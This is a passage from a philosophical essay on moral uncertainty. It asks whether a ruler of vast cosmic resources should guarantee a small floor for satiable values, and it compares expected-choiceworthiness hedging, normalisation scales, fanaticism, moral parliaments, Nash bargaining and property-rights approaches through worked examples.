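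Another example is closer to her position. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole dose would restore Anne to half of full health or Charlotte to full health, and half a dose each would restore both to slightly less than half. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The table shows the welfare that each option produces on each view:

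| Option | Only human welfare counts | Both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half each | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that splitting the drug is not the best option on either view. It still seems the only responsible choice, because each alternative has an even chance of being a grave mistake.

The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny that moral doubts matter in this way. On their view, what Susan ought to do depends on whether the chimpanzee's welfare really counts, not on her opinion. Likewise, if it is best to fill the universe with happy people, the ruler ought to use every galaxy for that, however unsure she is. Weatherson adds that people who hedge care about doing whatever morality happens to require, when they should care about those who need their help, as a good person does.

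*Moral Uncertainty* answers with a variation on Susan's case. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long reflection, explaining what she had concluded about chimpanzees. Buying the letter seems obviously sensible. But whichever view is true, giving the whole dose to the right patient and keeping the $5 would be better still. So if Susan ought to do whatever is in fact best, she ought not to buy the letter. And even someone who cares about the wrong thing can act more or less rationally given what they care about.

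Harman also argues that a sincere moral belief is no excuse, since people have done monstrous things while certain they were right. The book agrees about people who never tried to find out whether they were wrong, but not about someone like Susan, who has weighed all the evidence she has.

I find the case of the letter convincing, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. If the linear theory is true, a floor is a mistake, even if it is a reasonable one. But the ruler needs advice she can follow without knowing which theory is true, and she can't follow "do what is in fact best" without knowing that.

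### Expected choiceworthiness

The simplest way to act under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most likely, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the ruler gives 60% credence to the linear theory and 40% to a satiable one, so she refuses the floor. She then notices that a "happy" life could mean a pleasant one or one in which people get what they want, and she splits her 60% equally between the two versions. Each now has 30%, which makes the satiable theory the most likely, so she funds the floor although she has learned nothing about that theory's merits.

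Susan could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right. This rule solves the problem of counting, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake, and she would never split the drug if she followed it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is an option's average value across moral theories, weighted by credence in each theory. The last column of Susan's table shows this average.

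They argue that we should treat moral doubts like any other doubts. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of pi should pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, even though it could not have been different. A person who wonders whether to eat chicken may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens feel or about which feelings matter. It would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding.

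### When a floor passes the test

Let V be the value, on the linear theory, of using all resources in the best way, and suppose that a floor has no value on that theory. A floor that uses a share ε leaves (1 − ε)V. On the satiable theory, the floor adds S, and it makes no difference what happens to the remaining resources. If the ruler's credence in the satiable theory is p, the expected choiceworthiness of the two options is:

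- without a floor: (1 − p)V
- with a floor: pS + (1 − p)(1 − ε)V

The floor is therefore better only if

pS > (1 − p)εV

For one galaxy in 20 billion, ε is 5 × 10^-11. The answer then depends on p and on the ratio V/S, which measures how much more is at stake on the linear theory than on the satiable one:

| V/S | The floor passes if credence in the satiable theory exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | one in 20 billion |
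| 1 million | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 4.8% |
| 20 billion | 50% |
| 180 billion | 90% |
| 10 trillion | 99.8% |

If the theories' whole ranges of value are equal (V = S), almost any credence in the satiable theory is enough to justify the floor. If V is 20 billion times S, the galaxy is worth the same on both theories, so the ruler must think the satiable theory more likely than not. Even if she is 90% confident in it, expected value no longer favors the floor once V/S exceeds 1.8 × 10^11, because the galaxy is then worth more than nine times as much on the linear theory.

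Ratios this large are plausible. Suppose that a good life has the same value on both theories, but the satiable theory concerns only the 8 billion people now alive. If 10^35 lives are possible, as estimated, V/S is about 10^25. The galaxy could have supported 5 × 10^24 lives, so a credence of one in 100 trillion in the linear theory would be enough for the expected loss to outweigh the floor's benefit. If the two theories were equally likely, the floor could use no more resources than 8 billion of those possible lives would need, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of what one star provides.

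### If both theories value the floor

A linear theory need not treat the floor as a complete waste, since it may count the happiness of the people the floor supports. Let q be the value of the floor on the linear theory, as a fraction of what the same resources could achieve in their best use. The loss shrinks from εV to (1 − q)εV, and the condition becomes

pS > (1 − p)(1 − q)εV

In the case where S = εV and the floor needed a credence above 50%, the threshold falls to one third if q is a half, and to about 9% if q is 0.9. If the floor does harm by the linear theory's standard, q is negative. Someone who believes that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy might think a protected forest does such harm. If q is −1, the threshold rises to two thirds.

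The size of q depends on how much better the best use of resources would be than ordinary good uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "valorium" to mean whatever would produce the most value per unit of resources, and asks whether nearly all other likely uses produce less than a thousandth as much. If so, q is almost zero for an ordinary happy society. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy, which suggests that the best experiences could be far better than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. The paper takes no position, and human testimony seems a poor guide to minds that someone might design for bliss.

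### Choosing a common scale

Moral theories do not usually specify a value for V/S. If we multiply every number a theory assigns by a thousand, it still ranks all options and gambles in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how its units compare with those of another theory.

Even when two moral theories share a judgement, it may not fix a single exchange rate between their units of value, as *Moral Uncertainty* shows. Utilitarians value each year of good life equally, whereas prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who have had less. Both agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving one person aged 16 is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. Saving one aged 64 is still worth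 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. If we treat saving one person as equally valuable on both theories, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units at age 16 and about 17 at age 64.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. If the ruler's only options are a floor and no floor, this makes the galaxy equally important on both theories, so she needs a credence above 50% in the theory that favors the floor. If she could also destroy everything, the difference between her best and worst options on the linear theory would be V instead of εV, and a credence of one in 20 billion would be enough. Adding an option that she would reject on either theory can therefore change her decision about the floor.

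To avoid this, she could equalise the ranges over all possible futures instead of her available options, which again gives V = S. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the scale then depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who equalised ranges this way would have cut the weight she gave each life on the linear theory to less than a billionth of its previous value. It seems absurd for happy lives to count for less because there is room for more of them.

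MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. They want to give each theory "equal say", so that its influence depends only on the credence it receives. Suppose half of the futures the ruler considers fully realise the satiable value and the rest don't realise it at all. Suppose also that one in a million fully realises the linear value and the rest don't realise it at all. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is then 0.5S for the satiable theory and about 0.001V for the linear one. Setting the two equal makes V 500 times S, so a credence of one in 40 million is enough to justify the floor.

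The results for one galaxy are:

| Common scale | V/S | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges over the two options | 20 billion | 50% |
| Equal ranges over all futures | 1 | one in 20 billion |
| Equal variance, in the example above | 500 | one in 40 million |
| One good life has equal value | about 10^25 | within about one in 600 trillion of certainty |

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli points out that fairness is no reason to give theories an equal say, since theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a great deal is at stake on one theory and very little on another, a fair procedure shouldn't hide the difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this, and recommend equal variance only where there is no fact about how the theories compare.

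Avoiding such comparisons also carries a practical risk. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods of this kind, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse by every theory the person finds at all credible. The simplest case is someone who equalises the stakes separately for each decision. Suppose the ruler slightly favours the linear theory today and will slightly favour the satiable one tomorrow. Today she can gain 1 unit on the linear theory but lose 10 on the satiable one, and tomorrow she can do the reverse. If she treats the two theories' stakes as equal each day, she accepts both trades and ends up 9 units worse off on each theory.

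Christian Tarsney argues that precise comparisons are often possible within groups of theories that share strong principles. A person's reasons for doubting her old view can also help to compare it with a new one. Suppose a woman who cares a hundred times more about her family than about strangers begins to think that everyone matters equally. If she was persuaded because it seems arbitrary who her relatives are, she might extend to strangers the concern she had for her family. If she finds an impartial theory more elegant, she might reduce her concern for her family to the level she had for strangers. The linear theory she takes seriously would have a hundred times more at stake in the first case than in the second.

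These direct comparisons weaken the case for the floor. They usually rest on something that both theories value, such as a life or the relief of pain, and vastly more of it is then at stake under the linear theory. The scales on which a tiny credence is enough to support the floor instead stipulate that the theories' totals or spreads are equal, without comparing anything the theories have in common.

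### What the Forethought papers conclude

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion about views of whole futures. They imagine someone who divides her credence equally between three utilitarian views. On one, value has no limit in either direction. On another, goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, and on the last, both have limits. She must choose between two plans:

| Plan | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
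|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If she assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, the cautious plan scores far higher. With extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, it scores about 0.53. The ambitious plan scores about −333, almost entirely because the worst future is worth −10,000 on the view that limits only goodness. If she equalises variance instead, the two plans score nearly the same, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

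She could also compare the views in pairs. Suffering seems equally bad on the unlimited view and the view that limits only goodness, and happiness seems equally good on the two views that limit goodness. When she links these comparisons, the unlimited view has the most at stake, and the ambitious plan wins clearly.

The essay cautiously concludes that, on the most plausible scales, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on unlimited views. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers five ways of setting a scale, including one that holds the badness of a stubbed toe fixed across views, and says philosophers have not agreed on any of them. The best future is not worth more on a view with a reasonable limit than on an unlimited one under any of the five. Under some, it is worth the same on both views, and those are the scales that suit a guaranteed minimum.

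Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one way to resist this. Someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might want unlimited views to have influence where it would do the most good. She would then concentrate their influence on universes that offered far more value than this one, leaving them very little here. That would greatly strengthen the case for a floor, but the ruler would have to set aside what she knows about her own universe.

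### Fanaticism

If linear theories have so much more at stake, a tiny credence in one could control every decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The first contains a collapsed person the robot can see, and the second has an even chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores entering the first room at −2 and the second at −1, because the second has two expected survivors. It has 1% credence in a theory on which abandoning someone in plain sight is a grave wrong, which scores the first room at −1,000 and the second at −10,000. Weighted by credence, the average is about −12 for the first room and −101 for the second, so the robot enters the first, even though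 it has 99% credence in the theory that favours the second.

Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is maximally fanatical by their definition. They propose discarding the most extreme evaluations before averaging, or ranking options by their median evaluation, with each theory weighted by its credence. Neither proposal gives much support to a floor. If the ruler has a credence of 90% in the linear theory, the median evaluation of each option is the linear one, so the ruler would reject the floor however few resources it needed. A rule that ignores unlikely theories when satisfying them would take a lot of resources may also ignore them when it would take very few.

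Another response is to give zero credence to theories with extreme stakes. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects this because no evidence could then change one's mind. Accepting the fanatical conclusion doesn't work either if the stakes can be infinite. The ruler should give some credence to a theory on which abandoning a sacred forest is infinitely wrong, and some to a theory on which protecting it is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of both options is then undefined, so the method can't rank them.

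The book's main reply is that fanaticism is also a problem for ordinary uncertainty about facts. There is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only people who go to church, and nobody has a wholly satisfactory account of how to weigh that chance. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral theories as well. So fanaticism is no special reason to ignore moral uncertainty, but the reply leaves open what the ruler should do with her galaxy until a solution is found.

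The problem arises even when the stakes are finite. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses, then others on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Each step multiplies the stakes by at least a hundred, but we know too little about these theories to be a hundred times less confident at each step. The more extreme theory therefore always dominates the calculation, and the expected value of the best use has no limit. The paper takes this as a sign that the scales behind this result give too much weight to theories with extreme stakes.

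That seems right to me, but it doesn't fix the hedging argument as Bostrom and colleagues state it. They suggest that "some positive probability" may be enough for a floor if giving a value its due is trivial. That holds only on scales that put a low limit on what is at stake under the linear theory, and they give no reason for choosing such a scale. The ruler might not need such a scale with a different method, such as the moral parliament.

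### Waiting instead

If Susan should pay $5 for a letter that would settle her doubts, then perhaps the ruler should spend time on moral reflection before deciding about the galaxy.

Suppose that waiting loses a share d of all resources, does not damage the satiable value, and reveals which theory is true. She then funds the floor only if the satiable theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of waiting is pS + (1 − p)(1 − d)V, which is higher than that of an immediate floor whenever d is less than ε.

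One loss from waiting is that part of the universe moves out of reach. Because space is expanding, light sent a year from now would get one light year less far, measured in today's distances. Ord puts the radius of the affectable universe at 16.5 billion light years, so it loses about 1.8 × 10^-10 of its volume each year, or three to four galaxies. On the linear theory, a floor of one galaxy is therefore as great a loss as waiting about 100 days. If the floor were her only concern, delaying would hardly be worthwhile.

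But reflection might also improve how she uses the other galaxies. Even a 1% improvement would make up for tens of millions of years of delayed expansion. The greater danger is that something goes wrong while she waits. On the linear theory, an added one-in-a-million risk of losing everything is as bad as giving up 20,000 galaxies.

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several ways to postpone irreversible decisions, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and laws that lapse unless governments renew them. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that would be. He thinks it would probably keep many options open and let many moral viewpoints flourish. A guaranteed minimum could help by preserving those viewpoints.

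Delay works as a hedge only if people then reflect honestly. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change her mind could make sure she never heard them. Supporters of a floor also shouldn't expect reflection to favour them, since Forethought sees little reason to think it would make people easier to satisfy. But the dictator can't use that as an argument for waiting, because if she already expects reflection to lower her credence in the satiable theory, she should lower it now.

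Some values could be permanently lost while the ruler reflects. If the last speakers of a language die during a century of reflection, she can't bring it back if she later learns that it mattered. She can avoid this by supporting such values while she reflects, which would need far less than a galaxy. She could also reserve the galaxy provisionally and take it back if she became convinced that the linear theory was true. That would be a better hedge for her than a permanent floor, but the people who depended on the galaxy would have no guarantee of keeping it.

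## Moral uncertainty as a ground: giving each theory a share

The ruler needed a common scale for her theories to hedge by expected value, and the most natural scales favoured the linear theory. Other methods need no common scale, so nobody has to say how many happy lives a forest is worth. Instead, she gives each theory some influence over the decision, according to her credence in it, and considers what imaginary representatives of the theories would agree to. The best known of these methods is the moral parliament, which Bostrom and colleagues mention.

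To compare the methods, suppose the ruler has 99% credence in the linear theory and 1% in a satiable theory, which one galaxy out of 20 billion (ε = 5 × 10^-11) would fully satisfy.

### How the parliament works

Bostrom had the idea of a moral parliament in 2006, and Newberry and Ord gave the first formal account of it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates may propose new options, agree on a compromise or trade votes on one motion for votes on another. The person then does whatever the parliament decides.

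In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry, and likes them in that order. Her parliament has 40 delegates who think only human welfare counts, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who think eating pork is always wrong. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine. But 60 delegates strongly object to the pie, 10 to the linguine and none to the curry. They think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, though they admit the example is too loosely specified to prove it.

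The outcome depends heavily on the voting rule. If the option with the most votes wins, any group with more than half the delegates can ignore everyone else. The ruler's 99 linear delegates would have no reason to negotiate with the one satiable delegate, just as a group of 51 would have no reason to negotiate with the other 49.

Newberry and Ord therefore prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a single delegate then has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, so the others have a reason to offer it something. But the lottery will sometimes select an option that hardly any delegates support. To avoid this, the option with the most votes actually wins, although the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but this parliament is imaginary,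 so we can stipulate that its delegates never do.

Without this bargaining, giving theories influence in proportion to credence does not produce compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested a voting scheme for artificial agents facing simplified moral dilemmas. Each theory received the same number of votes to use over time, weighted by the credence in that theory. A theory's representative could use all its votes on an action it only slightly preferred, and an option that no theory ranked first could not win, even if it was acceptable to all of them.

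### One galaxy before the parliament

Suppose that if the satiable delegate won the lottery, it would leave every galaxy but its own empty. The linear delegates would then face a 1% chance of losing almost everything, which is as bad for them as the certain loss of 200 million galaxies. They would give up one galaxy to avoid that risk. All 100 delegates would vote for the compromise, so the floor would pass.

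But the satiable delegate gains nothing by keeping the other galaxies empty. Suppose it would instead vote to reserve one galaxy and fill the rest with happy lives. The linear delegates then face only a 1% chance of losing one galaxy. Giving it up for certain would be a hundred times worse for them, so they refuse. Each side votes for its own plan, and the floor loses by 99 votes to one.

So the same credence can secure everything the satiable theory requires or nothing at all, depending on how its delegate would vote on matters that make no difference to the theory. Vote trading partly solves this. If there is one motion about the reserved galaxy and another about how to use the rest, the satiable delegate can offer its vote on the second in return for support on the first. Small parties in real parliaments often bargain this way. However, the other delegates have a reason to accept the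 offer only if the satiable delegate might otherwise vote against the linear plan, so the floor depends on a threat to waste galaxies just to gain leverage.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and apply Nash's rule, which we used earlier for bargains between people. They adapt it by raising each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of the person's credence in that theory. If the satiable theory receives a share x of all resources, up to ε, the ruler should choose the x that maximises

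(1 − x − d_L)^0.99 × (x/ε − d_S)^0.01

where d_L and d_S are how well the linear and satiable theories would do without an agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, this is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the theories' gains, weighted by credence. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so if some agreement would benefit every theory, the rule never leaves any theory with no gain, however low its credence.

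But imaginary bargainers have no real fallback, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery in which each theory has a chance of dictating the choice, and doing nothing. For the ruler's galaxy, the possibilities give very different results:

| If there is no agreement | d_L | d_S | The satiable theory receives |
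|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst possible outcome | 0 | 0 | a whole galaxy |
| Each gets its worst outcome among plans that waste nothing | 1 − ε | 0 | 1% of a galaxy |
| A lottery decides, and the satiable winner would waste the rest | 0.99 | 0.01 | a whole galaxy |
| A lottery decides, and the satiable winner would share the rest | 1 − 0.01ε | 0.01 | 1% of a galaxy |
| The linear plan goes ahead | 1 | 0 | nothing |

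The two lottery rows show the same problem as the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark in a note that the lottery is not well defined when one theory ranks several options equally at the top and the choice among them matters under other theories. They set this problem aside, but it arises for every satiable theory, because once such a theory has enough resources, it ranks all uses of the rest equally.

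They also give a reason to prefer the second row to the first. Abdullah, who awards charitable grants, is deciding between three reasonable applications when he receives a fourth, to inject rats with huge numbers of randomly selected chemicals. One of the other applications is at least as good as the fourth according to all his theories, and better according to at least one, so the fourth should not affect how he chooses among the rest. It might affect that choice if the disagreement point were the worst possible outcome. By the same reasoning, the ruler should ignore plans that leave galaxies empty for no purpose. But without those plans, the satiable theory has almost nothing to bargain with, and it receives 1% of what it needs.

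The rule also doesn't distinguish 1% of a galaxy from a 1% chance of a whole one, if the satiable theory values them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the method, because people who want to split a charitable budget between causes would rarely be as happy to toss a coin for all of it. This matters even more for a guaranteed minimum, because a 1% chance of a galaxy doesn't guarantee the theory any share of it.

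In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published 2024 version, they judged it neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### Giving each theory property

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts with a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Dividing the money 60–40 seems reasonable. But suppose that, on each theory, a dollar does five times as much good if given to the favoured cause as to the other. Every dollar moved to global health then raises expected choiceworthiness, so to maximise it she should give everything to global health. Following her favourite theory has the same result.

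In Lloyd's model, each theory has an imaginary owner who controls a share of the person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory. The owners can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other, and the person should do whatever results from their choices. For example, if one owner mainly wants the banker's money and the other wants her working hours, they can trade some of the money for some of the hours.

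Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop a version called Moral Marketplace Theory in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025). It builds on Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), which also gave resources to theories by credence. They use Nash's rule to settle trades, and the disagreement point is the outcome in which each theory spends its own share alone.

With 1% credence, the satiable theory's owner starts with 200 million galaxies and needs only one. This minimum is in place before any bargaining begins, so the owner doesn't have to threaten or persuade anyone to get it, and the owner of the linear theory cannot take it away.

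The satiable owner has no use for the remaining 199,999,999 galaxies. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George wonders whether to give his savings to a malaria charity or buy his dream car. One of his theories requires the gift and the other is indifferent, so the indifferent owner gains nothing by agreeing to give. They say that George may spend that owner's share on either. The ruler could likewise hand over the surplus galaxies or leave them empty. But one of the axioms behind Nash's rule excludes any outcome that could be improved for one side without making the other worse off. By that standard, she should use the surplus for happy lives.

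The surplus is more valuable if the satiable theory also implies that cruelty is wrong. Only a rule for everyone can prevent cruelty, and the satiable owner could offer its surplus to the linear owner in exchange for accepting one. The linear owner has 99% of all resources without a deal and would have practically everything with one, so it would benefit as long as the rule reduced what it could achieve by less than about 1%.

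Lloyd observes that moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity. If the banker had unlimited money, she could give both charities more than they could use. Great but finite wealth solves this problem only for the satiable theory, whose demands it can fully meet.

### Opposed and cruel values

Trade can also help when theories oppose each other directly. In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is wrong. Let f, c and m be the proportions of her savings that she gives to a fertility programme, a contraception programme and malaria nets. The two theories value her gifts at

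10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each owner funds its favourite programme, the gifts cancel out and both theories score 0. If they agree to spend everything on nets, both score 3. A ruler might be similarly torn between preserving wild forests and ending the suffering of wild animals. She could maintain forests in which animals suffer little, instead of spending half her budget on planting forests and the other half on clearing them.

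Indivisible choices, such as whether the ruler allows people to create digital minds, are harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each owner a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. In their first version the person follows the result of the lottery, and in their second she picks the option most likely to win. In an example where a person has 10% credence that he should push a man in front of a runaway trolley, the first version gives a 10% chance that he pushes. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The second version would give a theory with 1% credence no influence over an indivisible choice unless its owner had something to trade.

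Ownership also protects values that do not deserve it. Suppose the ruler has a one-in-a-billion credence that fights to the death between sentient creatures are glorious. That theory's owner would control 20 galaxies and could stage fights in all of them. The other owners could give that owner resources in exchange for not staging fights, but then it would gain from having cruel values. Proportional chances voting has the same weakness, since Newberry and Ord expect delegates to make concessions to keep options they abhor out of the lottery.

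We could forbid owners from harming anyone, as ordinary property law does, but whoever wrote the rule would again have to decide which beings can be harmed.

### Does the starting point assume the answer?

The property-rights approach gives the clearest support for a guaranteed minimum, but only because it grants each theory a share at the outset. A sceptic could say that this assumes an answer to the ruler's question of whether to guarantee a minimum.

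Greaves and Cotton-Barratt openly choose a disagreement point by whether it leads to satisfactory advice. Someone who already favors a guaranteed minimum will then choose a point that produces one. Lloyd argues that his starting point has an independent basis, because people in a market bargain from what they own, and it is fair for each theory to own a share equal to our credence in it. But Sepielli's objection to giving theories an equal say applies here too, since nobody wrongs a theory by ignoring it.

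The other argument for proportional shares is that many people find them intuitive. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation created to give away billions of dollars, divides money between different "worldviews" in roughly this way. Yet people also divide things evenly when they have no good reason to. Lloyd describes evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four-fifths into stocks. He reports that his own intuition about the banker survives reflection far better than this habit does, though other people's intuitions may not.

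The floor doesn't depend on exact proportions. The satiable theory needs only one 200-millionth of the share that Lloyd would give it, so any rule that guaranteed it even a millionth of that share would be enough. The argument therefore requires only that a theory the ruler takes seriously not be left with nothing if a negligible share would satisfy it, which is a much weaker premise than proportionality. Many people would accept this premise, but it is close to the case for epsilon-magnanimity itself, applied to theories in one person's mind instead of people in a society. The elaborate models make the idea precise but give an opponent little new reason to believe it.

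### What is at stake

An opponent with linear values might say that these methods ignore how much she would lose. The satiable theory's share would be the same if a galaxy could support only ten lives. Methods that avoid fanaticism have to accept this insensitivity to the size of the loss.

However, the methods do respond to how much a decision matters to a theory compared with other decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, which cares mostly about the money, and common-sense morality, which cares mostly about the killing. They score the combinations as follows:

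| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and both theories get an average score of 0. If she applies it to the choices together, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory, and both score 9.

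Similarly, the linear delegates might fight hard over a motion that concerned only the reserved galaxy. In a single decision about all 20 billion galaxies, that galaxy is a trivial part of what they care about, but it is all the satiable delegate cares about. The ruler should therefore decide about the floor and the rest of the universe together.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how one groups decisions as a serious defect. Nobody can plan every choice in her life at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord add that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Its choices can even form a cycle. If three equally credible theories rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds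 prefer C to A.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together whatever she can decide together. Jenny can easily choose among four combinations, even though she can't plan her whole life. This rule seems reasonable and suits a ruler dividing the universe in one settlement, but it is less helpful to a government that gives away galaxies one by one over thousands of years.

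None of this answers an opponent who thinks she can compare the theories directly, for example because both value a good life equally. She thinks a method that ignores the difference in stakes throws away relevant information. Her objection is weaker if the satiable theory is about the sanctity of a mountain or a duty to keep promises to the dead. It isn't clear that any number of happy lives equals a sacred mountain in value, so there may be no information to ignore. Giving each theory a share is therefore easiest to defend for values that have no common unit with the linear theory. For the welfare of existing people, the most popular part of a floor, the comparison is easier to make and is a reason against giving a share.

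### Splitting theories and small credences

When the ruler split the linear theory into two versions, the advice to follow one's favourite theory led to a different choice. Splitting a theory doesn't change the parliament's decision as long as the versions agree about that decision. Newberry and Ord point out that 90 utilitarian delegates have the same influence whether they form one group or ten groups of nine. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of Nash's rule has the same property, because a gain raised to the power 0.3, multiplied by itself, equals that gain raised to the power 0.6.

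Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original rule without these powers, under which splitting does make a difference. If two owners divide one unit of gains from trade, each receives half. If we replace one of them with two owners who want the same thing, the rule maximises g × g × (1 − g), where g is the share that goes to their theory, and that theory receives 2/3. Splitting could therefore change how much the satiable owner gives up for a rule against cruelty. It wouldn't affect the floor, which comes from the owner's initial share.

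Shares also prevent a church from claiming a thousand floors by splitting into a thousand sects. Credences add up to 100%, so the sects would have to divide the ruler's credence in the church, and all the theories together could never claim more than all the resources. The ruler's 1% could support up to 200 million satiable theories that each needed a galaxy.

Beyond that point, their shares would be too small. A theory with a credence of one in 100 billion would get only a fifth of a galaxy. In general, under the property-rights approach, a theory's share covers its own floor only if the ruler's credence in it is at least ε. The same condition holds under Nash's rule if disagreement leads to the worst possible outcome for everyone.

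A theory below the threshold might still get enough if its share is pooled with others, since one protected valley can serve several values. Most floors need much less than a galaxy. Providing a star for each of 8 billion people requires a credence of just under one in a trillion, and a reserve the size of the Solar System requires about one in 10^22. People can't judge whether their credence in a moral theory is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so in practice any theory they take at all seriously meets the condition.

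### A ruler without doubts

If the ruler is certain of the linear theory, the satiable theory gets no delegates and no resources, so no bargaining takes place. But under the property-rights approach, she can refuse the floor only if she is more than 99.999999995% certain. People are often wrong when they feel almost certain, so no one could reasonably claim that much certainty.

But these methods use people's actual credences, and a zealot may have no doubts. We could ask instead what she would do with the credences she ought to have. That would give us grounds to criticise her, but it would not give her a motive to accept the floor, which she sees as a waste of a galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues' argument is limited in the same way.

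People who are morally uncertain could try to build institutions that would make a later ruler keep the guaranteed minimum, even if that ruler had no doubts. They would do this because of their own uncertainty, but once they were gone, only the institutions would protect the minimum.

### Changing one's mind

A ruler who reflects on ethics will change her credences, and the shares should presumably change too. If her credence in the satiable theory fell from 1% to 0.1%, its share would fall from 200 million galaxies to 20 million. The floor would be at risk only if her credence fell below one in 20 billion, and it's hard to imagine a philosophical argument that could lower it that far. So even if the floor were open to revision, an honest ruler could keep it through almost any change of mind. By contrast, if she hedged by expected value, using a scale on which the galaxy was worth the same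 under both theories, she would withdraw the floor as soon as she thought the linear theory more likely.

She might also make the floor permanent, if the imaginary owners would agree to it. In Lloyd's model, each owner is certain that its own theory is true. The linear owner therefore expects honest reflection to bring it all the galaxies eventually, and would give up one forever only in return for something it could use in the meantime. The satiable owner could offer the use of its 200 million galaxies until reflection ends. If galaxies remain equally useful for a trillion years, using 200 million of them for 5,000 years is worth as much as keeping one for the whole period. The linear owner would gain from the deal if reflection took more than 5,000 years.

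But the satiable owner expects reflection to vindicate its own theory, so it has little reason to give anything up for permanence. It would do so mainly if it feared that the ruler would reflect badly or that someone would manipulate her. Otherwise the two owners would agree only to preserve, for now, what nobody could restore later.

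## Charity and generosity as a ground

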